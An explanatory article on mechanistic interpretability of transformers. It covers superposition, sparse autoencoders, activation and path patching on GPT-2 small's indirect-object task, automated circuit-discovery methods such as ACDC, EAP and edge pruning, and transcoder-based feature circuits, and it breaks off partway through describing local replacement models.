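# Two ways of explaining what a transformer computes: circuit discovery and flow-based attribution

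## What happens inside a transformer, and what would count as explaining it

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost all current language models. It takes in text and computes a score for every word that might come next. Anyone with a copy of the model can print every number in that computation, but there are millions or billions of them and none are labeled. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

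Researchers who want to explain a particular output usually take one of two approaches. In circuit discovery, they look for a small set of the model's parts whose interactions produce the output. In flow-based attribution, they trace the output's score backward to measure how much of it passed through each part of the model and how much came from each word of the input.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. A person could solve it by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), striking out any name that occurs twice, and saying the one that remains. The question is how GPT-2 small gets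 it right almost every time.

### From words to scores

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token. This vector is a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-2 small adds a second vector that marks the token's position. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, current models usually encode position later, inside the attention step.

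That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model updates at each token position. The model is a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The heads and MLP blocks read from the stream and add their outputs to it. Because they only add, whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless another component cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this to clear information from the stream.

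Attention heads move information between positions. Without them the vector at the last word, "to", would hold no trace of Mary. At position $i$ a single head computes

$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV},\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $d_k$ is the head's internal width. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ scores how well each earlier position matches the current one, and the softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one. This half of the head settles where to look. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ settles what to copy from there. The two halves are separate: a head might look at "Mary" and copy the name, or look at "Mary" and copy only the fact that a name stands there. And once the weights $a_{ij}$ are fixed, everything else in the head is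 linear, which both approaches exploit.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed input vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function to get an activation $n_u$. It then adds a fixed output vector $w_u$, scaled by that activation, to the stream, so the whole block contributes $\sum_u n_u w_u$. Many current models use a variant with an extra gate on each neuron. Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons are all called components.

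At the last position $n$, then, the stream after $L$ layers of $H$ heads is a plain sum:

$$x_n^{\text{final}}=x_n^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{head}^{\,l,h}_n+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{MLP}^{\,l}_n$$

The model multiplies this vector by one last matrix to get a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For the names task, Wang and colleagues tracked the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". One reason to prefer the logit difference is that it isolates the choice between the two names.

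Multiplication distributes over a sum, so the logit difference splits into one number per term. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat this decomposition as the basis for measuring each component's direct contribution. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. With the starting vector, that gives 157 numbers that add up to the logit difference. The model rescales the stream before each block and again before the final matrix, and the split is exact only if we treat that rescaling as a constant.

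Adding up direct contributions does not fully explain the prediction "Mary", because a head in layer 3 can matter without contributing directly to the output, by changing what a head in layer 9 reads. Even if we ignore the MLP blocks and all differences of position, a signal that passes through at most one head per layer has $13^{12}$ possible routes through GPT-2 small, about 23 trillion. That is too many for anyone to read through, so every method has to compress them.

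### Neurons, superposition and features

Knowing which parts of a transformer contributed to an output is of little use unless a reader can tell what those parts do, and neurons have been the hardest to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

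The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread across many neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active concept also produces a weak signal along the directions of several others, which is called interference. A network can tolerate interference if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and few are active together.

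Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in a tiny network with five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, stored as two pairs, with the two concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

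The things a network stores in this way are called features, but the word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three in the 2022 paper. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a model has discovered and people have not. The third, which they preferred, counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. Explanations written for people need something close to the second definition: a direction or unit inside the model that responds to something a person can name.

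To find such directions, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+b_e\big)_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, with ReLU setting any negative value to zero. Training penalizes both the squared error of the reconstruction and the total amount of feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each vector from as few active features as it can. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP block of 512 neurons, and the dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 features. They took no position on whether a model really consists of features or whether features are just a convenient description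 after the fact. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from its input.

Mixed neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. The same paper gives the best demonstration, using a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each calling for a different next word. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one situation and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

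In 2026, several researchers disputed this diagnosis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. In October, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job, but acknowledged that the figure depends on the chosen thresholds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the token "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The inputs that activate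 this neuron seem unrelated, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

That partly reconciles the new results with the old ones, which mostly sorted neurons by the text that activated them. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, still see ample evidence for superposition, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, accept that some neurons mix concepts. Explanations can also be long even when the neurons are readable. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations in one model with a 2.9% rise in loss. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed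 the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Those counts cover everything the model does with a token, and a single behaviour may need far fewer. Neurons now look like a serious alternative to SAE features as the units of an explanation.

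### Two answers to "why Mary?", and a harder one

Whatever units are used, explaining the answer "Mary" requires a comparison. Wang and colleagues made contrast prompts by filling their sentence templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, David gave a drink to". These prompts are grammatical, but no name repeats, so no single name is the right answer. The researchers had tried the cruder test of setting a component's output to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the usual output. Replacing the output with its average over other Mary-and-John prompts would not work either, because every such prompt contains a repeated name and the average would preserve the clue the model uses.

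Given the contrast prompts, one way to answer the question is with a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components or features and their connections that is said to produce the behaviour. Each component or feature is either in the circuit or outside it. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over three-name prompts, then letting the rest of the model run. The circuit is faithful if "Mary" still outscores the other name by about the usual margin. Their circuit has 26 heads, and the claim is that these heads, connected in this way, account for most of what the attention heads contribute to the task. It does not explain the MLP blocks, which were left on throughout the test, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are knocked out.

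A flow map shows how much each part of the model contributes to its output. Some methods start from a score, such as the logit for "Mary" or the logit difference, and divide it among the terms of the final sum. They then divide each term's share among whatever fed that term, and so on down to the input tokens. Suppose the logit difference is 4. One head in the last layer might receive 2.5, another −0.5 because it pushes toward "John", and the stream from the layers below the remaining 2. Ferrando and colleagues describe layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods whose rules for dividing keep the total constant from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Other methods run from the input upward and estimate how much of each token's vector came from each earlier token. Both approaches give every connection a number, though often a tiny one, instead of marking it as in or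 out.

A flow map can easily be made to look like a circuit. If we delete every connection that carries less than, say, 1% of the score, only a small graph of nodes and arrows remains. People who look for circuits also start by measuring an effect for each component and then choose a cutoff. It is therefore hard to tell from the shape of a diagram which kind of explanation it is.

The two methods produce numbers that mean different things. Swapping in a component's activation from the contrast prompt measures how much the output would change if the component behaved as it does on that prompt. Each number in a flow map is a share of the score the model actually produced, divided according to some rule. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of "Mary" over "John" on every prompt, perhaps because Mary is the more common name in the training text. The flow map attributes a quarter of the total score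 of 4 to this head. The swap gives zero, because the head does the same thing on both prompts. Both figures are correct, but only the swap result is relevant to why the model picked the *unrepeated* name.

A reader with either graph may still not know what the model will do with an untested sentence. Predicting that takes an explicit rule, a readable statement of when a feature fires, such as "if A came earlier and the current word is B, then C". Elhage and colleagues came close to such rules in 2021 for one-layer models without MLP blocks, whose weights they turned into tables of three-word patterns. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, connect the field to work on translating a network's internal representations into logical rules that a computer can execute.

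For the names task, one rule might be that the feature "repeated name" fires if the current word is a name that appeared earlier. This is more specific than the recipe of listing the names and removing the repeated one, which describes the task but not what any feature inside GPT-2 small responds to. It is also more specific than a circuit with a component labelled "detects repeats". If the feature also fires on a repeated "store", or doesn't fire when "John" comes back as "Johnny", the label may still fit, but the rule needs to be rewritten.

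## The case for circuits found by intervention

Researchers who look for circuits hold that a component belongs in the explanation of a behaviour only if changing it changes the behaviour. They treat other evidence as circumstantial. A head can attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the end of the sentence without affecting the answer, because later components may not use what it wrote. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to some of the field's hand-drawn circuits, in which researchers connected two heads because one attended strongly to the other's position. To test a component, researchers change it, leave the rest of the model alone, and check whether the answer changes.

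### Patching components and connections

The basic experiment is activation patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, define the effect of an activation $e$, up to its sign, as

$$\Delta_e = L\big(x \mid \operatorname{do}(e=e')\big)-L(x)$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $e'$ is the same activation on the contrast prompt, and $L$ measures the behaviour, usually as a logit difference. The "do" comes from the mathematics of causal inference and marks a value that the experimenter sets. In practice, a researcher runs the model on the contrast prompt and stores its activations. The researcher then runs the original prompt, overwrites one activation with the stored value, and lets everything after it recompute. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 2, the effect is −1.5, and the component was helping the right name.

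The answer depends on the contrast prompt by design. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changed only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves the model roughly undecided between "Mary" and "John". Either way, a head that does the same thing on the original and contrast prompts scores zero, which people who favour this approach see as its main advantage.

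*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that these effects are not additive. If either of two heads can do a job alone, patching each one separately may change nothing, while patching both destroys the behaviour. Ranking components by their individual effects is therefore only a first step toward finding a circuit.

Patching a head also changes every later component that reads from it, so the result mixes the head's direct effect on the logits with its effects through other heads. Wang and colleagues separated these with path patching, which tests the connection from one head (the sender) to one input of a later component (the receiver):

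1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value on the contrast prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Only the MLP blocks recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver's input would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it recompute.

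The other heads are frozen in step 2, so no signal can reach the receiver through them, though it can still pass through MLP blocks. The receiver can be a head's query, key or value input. It can also be the final residual stream, where the test measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended the method to any number of paths at once.

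### The 26 heads that find "Mary"

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward, looking at each stage for the earlier heads that fed the ones they had just found. They found seven groups of heads, which the table lists in roughly the order they act on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | Acts at | Looks mainly at | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
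| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | S-inhibition heads (two through values, one through keys) |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | S-inhibition heads (two through values, two through keys) |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | logits |
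| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | logits, with the sign reversed |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | logits, mostly once the name movers are off |

The search at the logits found only a few heads with large direct effects. Patching the "name movers", heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero), cut the logit difference sharply. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To test whether they would copy any name, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name early in the model by each head's output-value matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference instead, because these two heads attend to names in the same way but lower those names' logits. Wang and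 colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which limits the loss when it is wrong.

The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of their query, which the model forms at "to". Their value input only supplies the name to copy, and their key at "Mary" comes too early in the sentence to contain much about which name will repeat. Using path patching, the researchers found four heads that feed the query. When they patched all four connections, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" toward the first "John". The four heads therefore steer attention away from the subject of the sentence (hence the name S-inhibition), leaving "Mary" as the name to copy.

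They do this with two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts where one or both pointed the wrong way. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the name is unrelated. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

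The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so an earlier component must have written there that the name is repeated. Duplicate-token heads do this by attending from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads do it indirectly, relying on a previous-token head that writes at "went" that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the induction head's query matches the key at "went", so the head attends to "went". In other settings, induction heads use this mechanism to predict that "went" will follow "John" again. Here their output indicates the position of the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out exactly how.

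The circuit also suggested a way to make the model choose the wrong name. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With "John" in the extra sentence instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but the circuit-based prediction did hold on prompts outside the set they had used to find the heads.

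### Faithfulness

Since a circuit is a subgraph of a model, anyone can run it and compare it with the whole. Faithfulness is how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Hanna and colleagues regard it as what justifies studying a circuit at all, since conclusions about a small graph that behaves differently from the model could mislead. They define it for connections. Let $i_{uv}$ be 1 if the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Then $v$ receives

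$$\sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,z_u+(1-i_{uv})\,z_u'\big)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run and $z_u'$ is its output on the contrast prompt. If the model scores $b$ on the original prompts and $b'$ on the contrast prompts, and the circuit scores $m$, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

A circuit that matches the model gets 1, and a circuit that does no better than the model on contrast prompts gets 0.

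Wang and colleagues used a simpler version that replaces whole heads with averages. Their circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. But a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one, either circuit alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out the other. So they added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still behaved alike.

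Removing random heads or whole groups produced only small differences, but when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a difference of up to 3.09. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was also about as faithful as the full one, although random removals more easily showed that it was incomplete. The 87% is good evidence that the 26 heads can do most of what the model's attention heads do on this task, but much weaker evidence that the model uses only those heads.

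The formula has a weakness of its own when $b$ and $b'$ are close together. Wu and Barez give the example of a multiple-choice question on marketing, where the measure is the probability of the right option minus the average of the wrong ones. The model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on its contrast prompt, while a circuit scored 0.10. By the usual formula, this circuit is more than 200% faithful. Their replacement penalizes a deviation in either direction:

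$$1-\min\left(\left|\frac{b-m}{b-b'}\right|,\,1\right)$$

The same circuit now gets 0. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that switching the replacement values between zeros, averages and contrast activations can also reverse the ranking of the methods that find circuits.

### Automating the search

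Searching by hand took researchers many rounds of patching and judgment. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the search as three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts and a measure for it. They then decide how finely to divide the model, which gives a graph of components and connections. Finally, they patch until only the necessary connections remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching.

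ACDC starts with the whole graph and visits the components from the output back to the input. At each component, it tries removing each incoming connection in turn by feeding in the contrast activation. It uses the KL divergence to measure how far the reduced graph's output probabilities are from the full model's. If removing a connection increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently removes it. Later tests run on the reduced graph, so each decision depends on the earlier ones.

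One test of ACDC used a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" so that the second year is later than the first. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in that earlier analysis.

ACDC's results depended on how it was run. On the names task, it missed the negative name movers whenever it judged connections by the logit difference, because removing a head that pushes toward "John" improves the score. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. In one task, the order in which it visited the connections changed the result. Conmy and colleagues also tested it on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, which meant they knew the correct circuits. ACDC recovered these perfectly when it patched in zeros but did poorly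 when it patched in contrast activations. This is the opposite of the usual advice for language models.

The next methods replaced the search with an estimate. Edge attribution patching, or EAP ("edge" is the graph theorist's word for a connection), asks how steeply the output changes with each activation and assumes that the slope stays constant all the way to the patched value. For a connection from $u$ to $v$, the estimate is

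$$\Delta_{uv}\approx (z_u'-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the measure with respect to the input of $v$. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all connections together, and the circuit consists of the $k$ connections with the largest estimates.

A one-line model shows how EAP's estimate can go wrong. Let the output be $3\cdot\max(h-1,0)$, and let patching move $h$ from 2 to 0. The output falls from 3 to 0, so the true effect is −3. EAP multiplies the slope at $h=2$, which is 3, by the change of −2 to get −6. This estimate is twice too large because EAP assumes the slope stays constant, but the output stops falling once $h$ drops below 1. If patching instead moves $h$ from 0 to 2, EAP misses the effect entirely. The slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero, but the true effect is +3.

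The same error occurs in real models. Syed and colleagues compared estimates with true patching effects on a task about documenting Python functions. The estimates were on average about twice as large as the true effects and explained only 27% of their variation ($R^2=0.27$). Yet EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. The order of the estimates apparently mattered more than their size, though the researchers add that hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard. They got even better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on what was left.

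Integrated gradients, a method that researchers first developed for measuring the importance of a model's inputs, averages the slope over the whole route. In the example the slope is 3 between 2 and 1 and zero between 1 and 0, for an average of 1.5. Multiplied by −2, that gives −3, the true effect. Hanna and colleagues applied the idea to connections and called the result EAP-IG:

$$\Delta_{uv}\approx (z_u'-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\Big)$$

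Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the original and contrast prompts, and the model runs on $m$ blends of the two. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$. In the toy example, the slopes at five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) are 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3. They give an estimate of −3.6, which is much closer to the true effect than −6.

The toy example makes the method look better than it is, because it has only one activation to change. In a transformer, blending the inputs changes every activation at once, often along a curve. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the EAP-IG formula is not strictly the integrated gradient of an internal component. The strict version multiplies each slope by the change in activation over that step, though the two versions agreed closely in their tests. Neither version measures the effect of changing one connection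 while the rest stay fixed. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG was better than EAP at ranking the most important connections at the top, but its scores were not consistently closer to the true patching effects. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP-IG avoided a failure of EAP, which undervalued the connection from the input to the first MLP block and produced completely unfaithful circuits until they included 1,000 connections.

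The exact search used by ACDC still has some appeal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits retained 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size retained only 2–15%.

Automation also lost information about position. Wang and colleagues specified *where* each head acts, whereas ACDC and EAP give each connection one score for the whole prompt. Haklay and colleagues show that this can hide a connection, because scores of +100 at one word and −100 at another add up to zero. On the names task, allowing such cancellation changed 17% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of prompts changed about 4%. Their version of EAP scores each position separately. It also scores connections between positions by estimating the effect of changing a single earlier key or value, or the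 current query. For prompts of different lengths, they first label stretches of text by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject.

All of this work averages over many prompts, which also cancels noise. Explaining why a model gave one particular answer doesn't allow for such averaging. Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG often fails on a single prompt but succeeds on a paraphrase, and that the resulting circuit also works for the original prompt. They therefore generate many candidate circuits and keep the best. On average, a circuit with about 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on an exam question.

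### Learning which parts to keep

EAP and EAP-IG score each connection as if it were the only one to be patched, and then patch nearly all of them. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead train the circuit as a whole. They freeze the model and give each connection a dial $z_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, so that component $v$ computes

$$y_v=f_v\Big(\sum_u \big(z_{uv}\,y_u+(1-z_{uv})\,y_u'\big)\Big)$$

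where $y_u$ is the output of $u$ and $y_u'$ its output on the contrast prompt. At 1 the connection is intact, and at 0 it carries only the contrast activation. Gradient descent adjusts all the dials together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed connections toward a target. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 turns every dial into a yes or no. Dials on connections alone rarely produced very small circuits, so the researchers added a dial for each component that can switch off all its outgoing connections.

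Training this way lets the choice of one connection depend on the others. On a version of the names task with many sentence templates, edge pruning needed 2.65 times fewer connections than the next-best method to reach the same faithfulness. It also recovered the exact circuits of two compiled transformers. Bhaskar and colleagues used it on CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, to find one circuit for a logic task set by instruction and another for the same task set by example. Each circuit had about 1,500 of the model's 3.88 million connections (about 0.04%). The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's connections, and each worked fairly well on the other's prompts. The model apparently solves the task in much the same way in both settings, which would be hard to tell from its outputs.

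Edge pruning produces a circuit of one size, so a researcher who wants another size has to repeat the training. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns a single ordering of the model's parts that can be used to produce a circuit of any size. The method currently leads the field's main shared benchmark.

Each of the $N$ parts has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random budget $k$ between 1 and $N-1$, the number of parts to keep this time. It then gives each part a dial

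$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=k$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the dials add up to $k$. This is a soft top-$k$ mask. With three parts scoring 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives dials of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. As in edge pruning, each part's output is a blend of its own computation, weighted by $\alpha_i$, and its contrast activation. The algorithm runs the model, checks how well the original behaviour survived, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

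Raising the budget turns up each part's dial but keeps their ranking the same. After training, a researcher can keep the top 10 parts or the top 1,000, and the smaller circuit will always be contained in the larger one, which is why the method is named after Russian dolls. Because the budget is random, a part gets a high score only if it helps across many circuit sizes.

Arora and colleagues also proved a link to integrated gradients. At the first step all scores are zero, so every dial has the same value, $t=k/N$. Let $g_i(t)$ be the slope of the logit difference with respect to dial $i$ when all dials stand at $t$, and let $\bar g(t)$ be the average slope over all parts. The slope with respect to the score is then

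$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=t(1-t)\,\big[g_i(t)-\bar g(t)\big]$$

The factor $t(1-t)$ is the steepness of the sigmoid at that point. The average comes off because the dials must still add up to $k$, so turning one up turns the others down. Drawing $k$ at random spreads $t$ evenly between 0 and 1, and the expected slope becomes

$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,\big[g_i(t)-\bar g(t)\big]\,dt$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The integral of $g_i(t)$ alone would be the integrated gradient of part $i$, along a path from the fully patched model at $t=0$ to the intact one at $t=1$. So in expectation, one training step gives each part its integrated gradient minus the average, with the middle of the path weighted most heavily. If the algorithm draws very small and very large budgets more often, in proportion to $1/(t(1-t))$, the extra weight cancels and the ordinary integrated gradient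 remains.

The theorem covers only the first step of plain gradient descent. Arora and colleagues mostly train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update. With Adam's usual settings, the first step depends on the sign of each slope and hardly on its size. From the second step on, the dials have different settings, so the algorithm measures each part in a model where the less useful parts are already mostly replaced. It can then detect interactions that integrated gradients miss.

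The scores it learns only rank the components. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the dials unchanged, so the scores cannot be shares of the output, as they would be in a flow map. The ranking also lacks descriptions of what the components do. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching but left people to interpret the surviving components, and the later algorithms do the same. A researcher who finds head 9.9 at the top of the list still has to work out, as Wang and colleagues did, that it copies names.

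## The case for circuits made of interpretable features

A researcher who works out what head 9.9 does in the names task may still know little about what it does elsewhere. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads and whole MLP blocks play many unrelated roles across the text a model handles, and it builds circuits out of features instead. An arrow in such a circuit might mean that a feature for Texas activates a feature for saying "Austin", which is easy to understand and can be proved wrong by an experiment.

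### Replacing the MLP blocks

In an early example, Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits by applying the same kind of estimate as EAP-IG to SAE features. The features with the largest estimates form the circuit. Because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, the circuit may also contain an error node, which represents the part of the activation that the features miss. One of the tests Marks and colleagues used pairs "The parents", which takes "are", with "The parent", which takes "is". Arora and colleagues reuse this test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

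SAE features are hard to follow through an MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that each feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. How a feature before the block affects one after it therefore depends on what else is active, and a gradient measured on one prompt may not hold on another.

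A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the whole block. Each of its features still has its own nonlinearity, but if the attention weights stay fixed, the path from one transcoder's features to the next transcoder's features consists only of sums and matrix multiplications. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used this linearity to find and evaluate a circuit in only one forward and one backward pass.

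Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell}=\operatorname{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ approximates the output of the MLP block. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training uses the same two kinds of penalty as an SAE, summed over all layers.

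A cross-layer transcoder shortens paths through the graph because its features can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same signal over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer has to represent it every time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1.

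The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error was about 22%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model. When they replaced all the MLP blocks with it at once, the small model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those the original model got wrong or found very easy.

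### From one prompt to a graph

A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its activations.
2. Replace every MLP block with the transcoder's features.
3. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's imitation.
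4. Freeze the attention weights and the normalization factors at their values from step 1.

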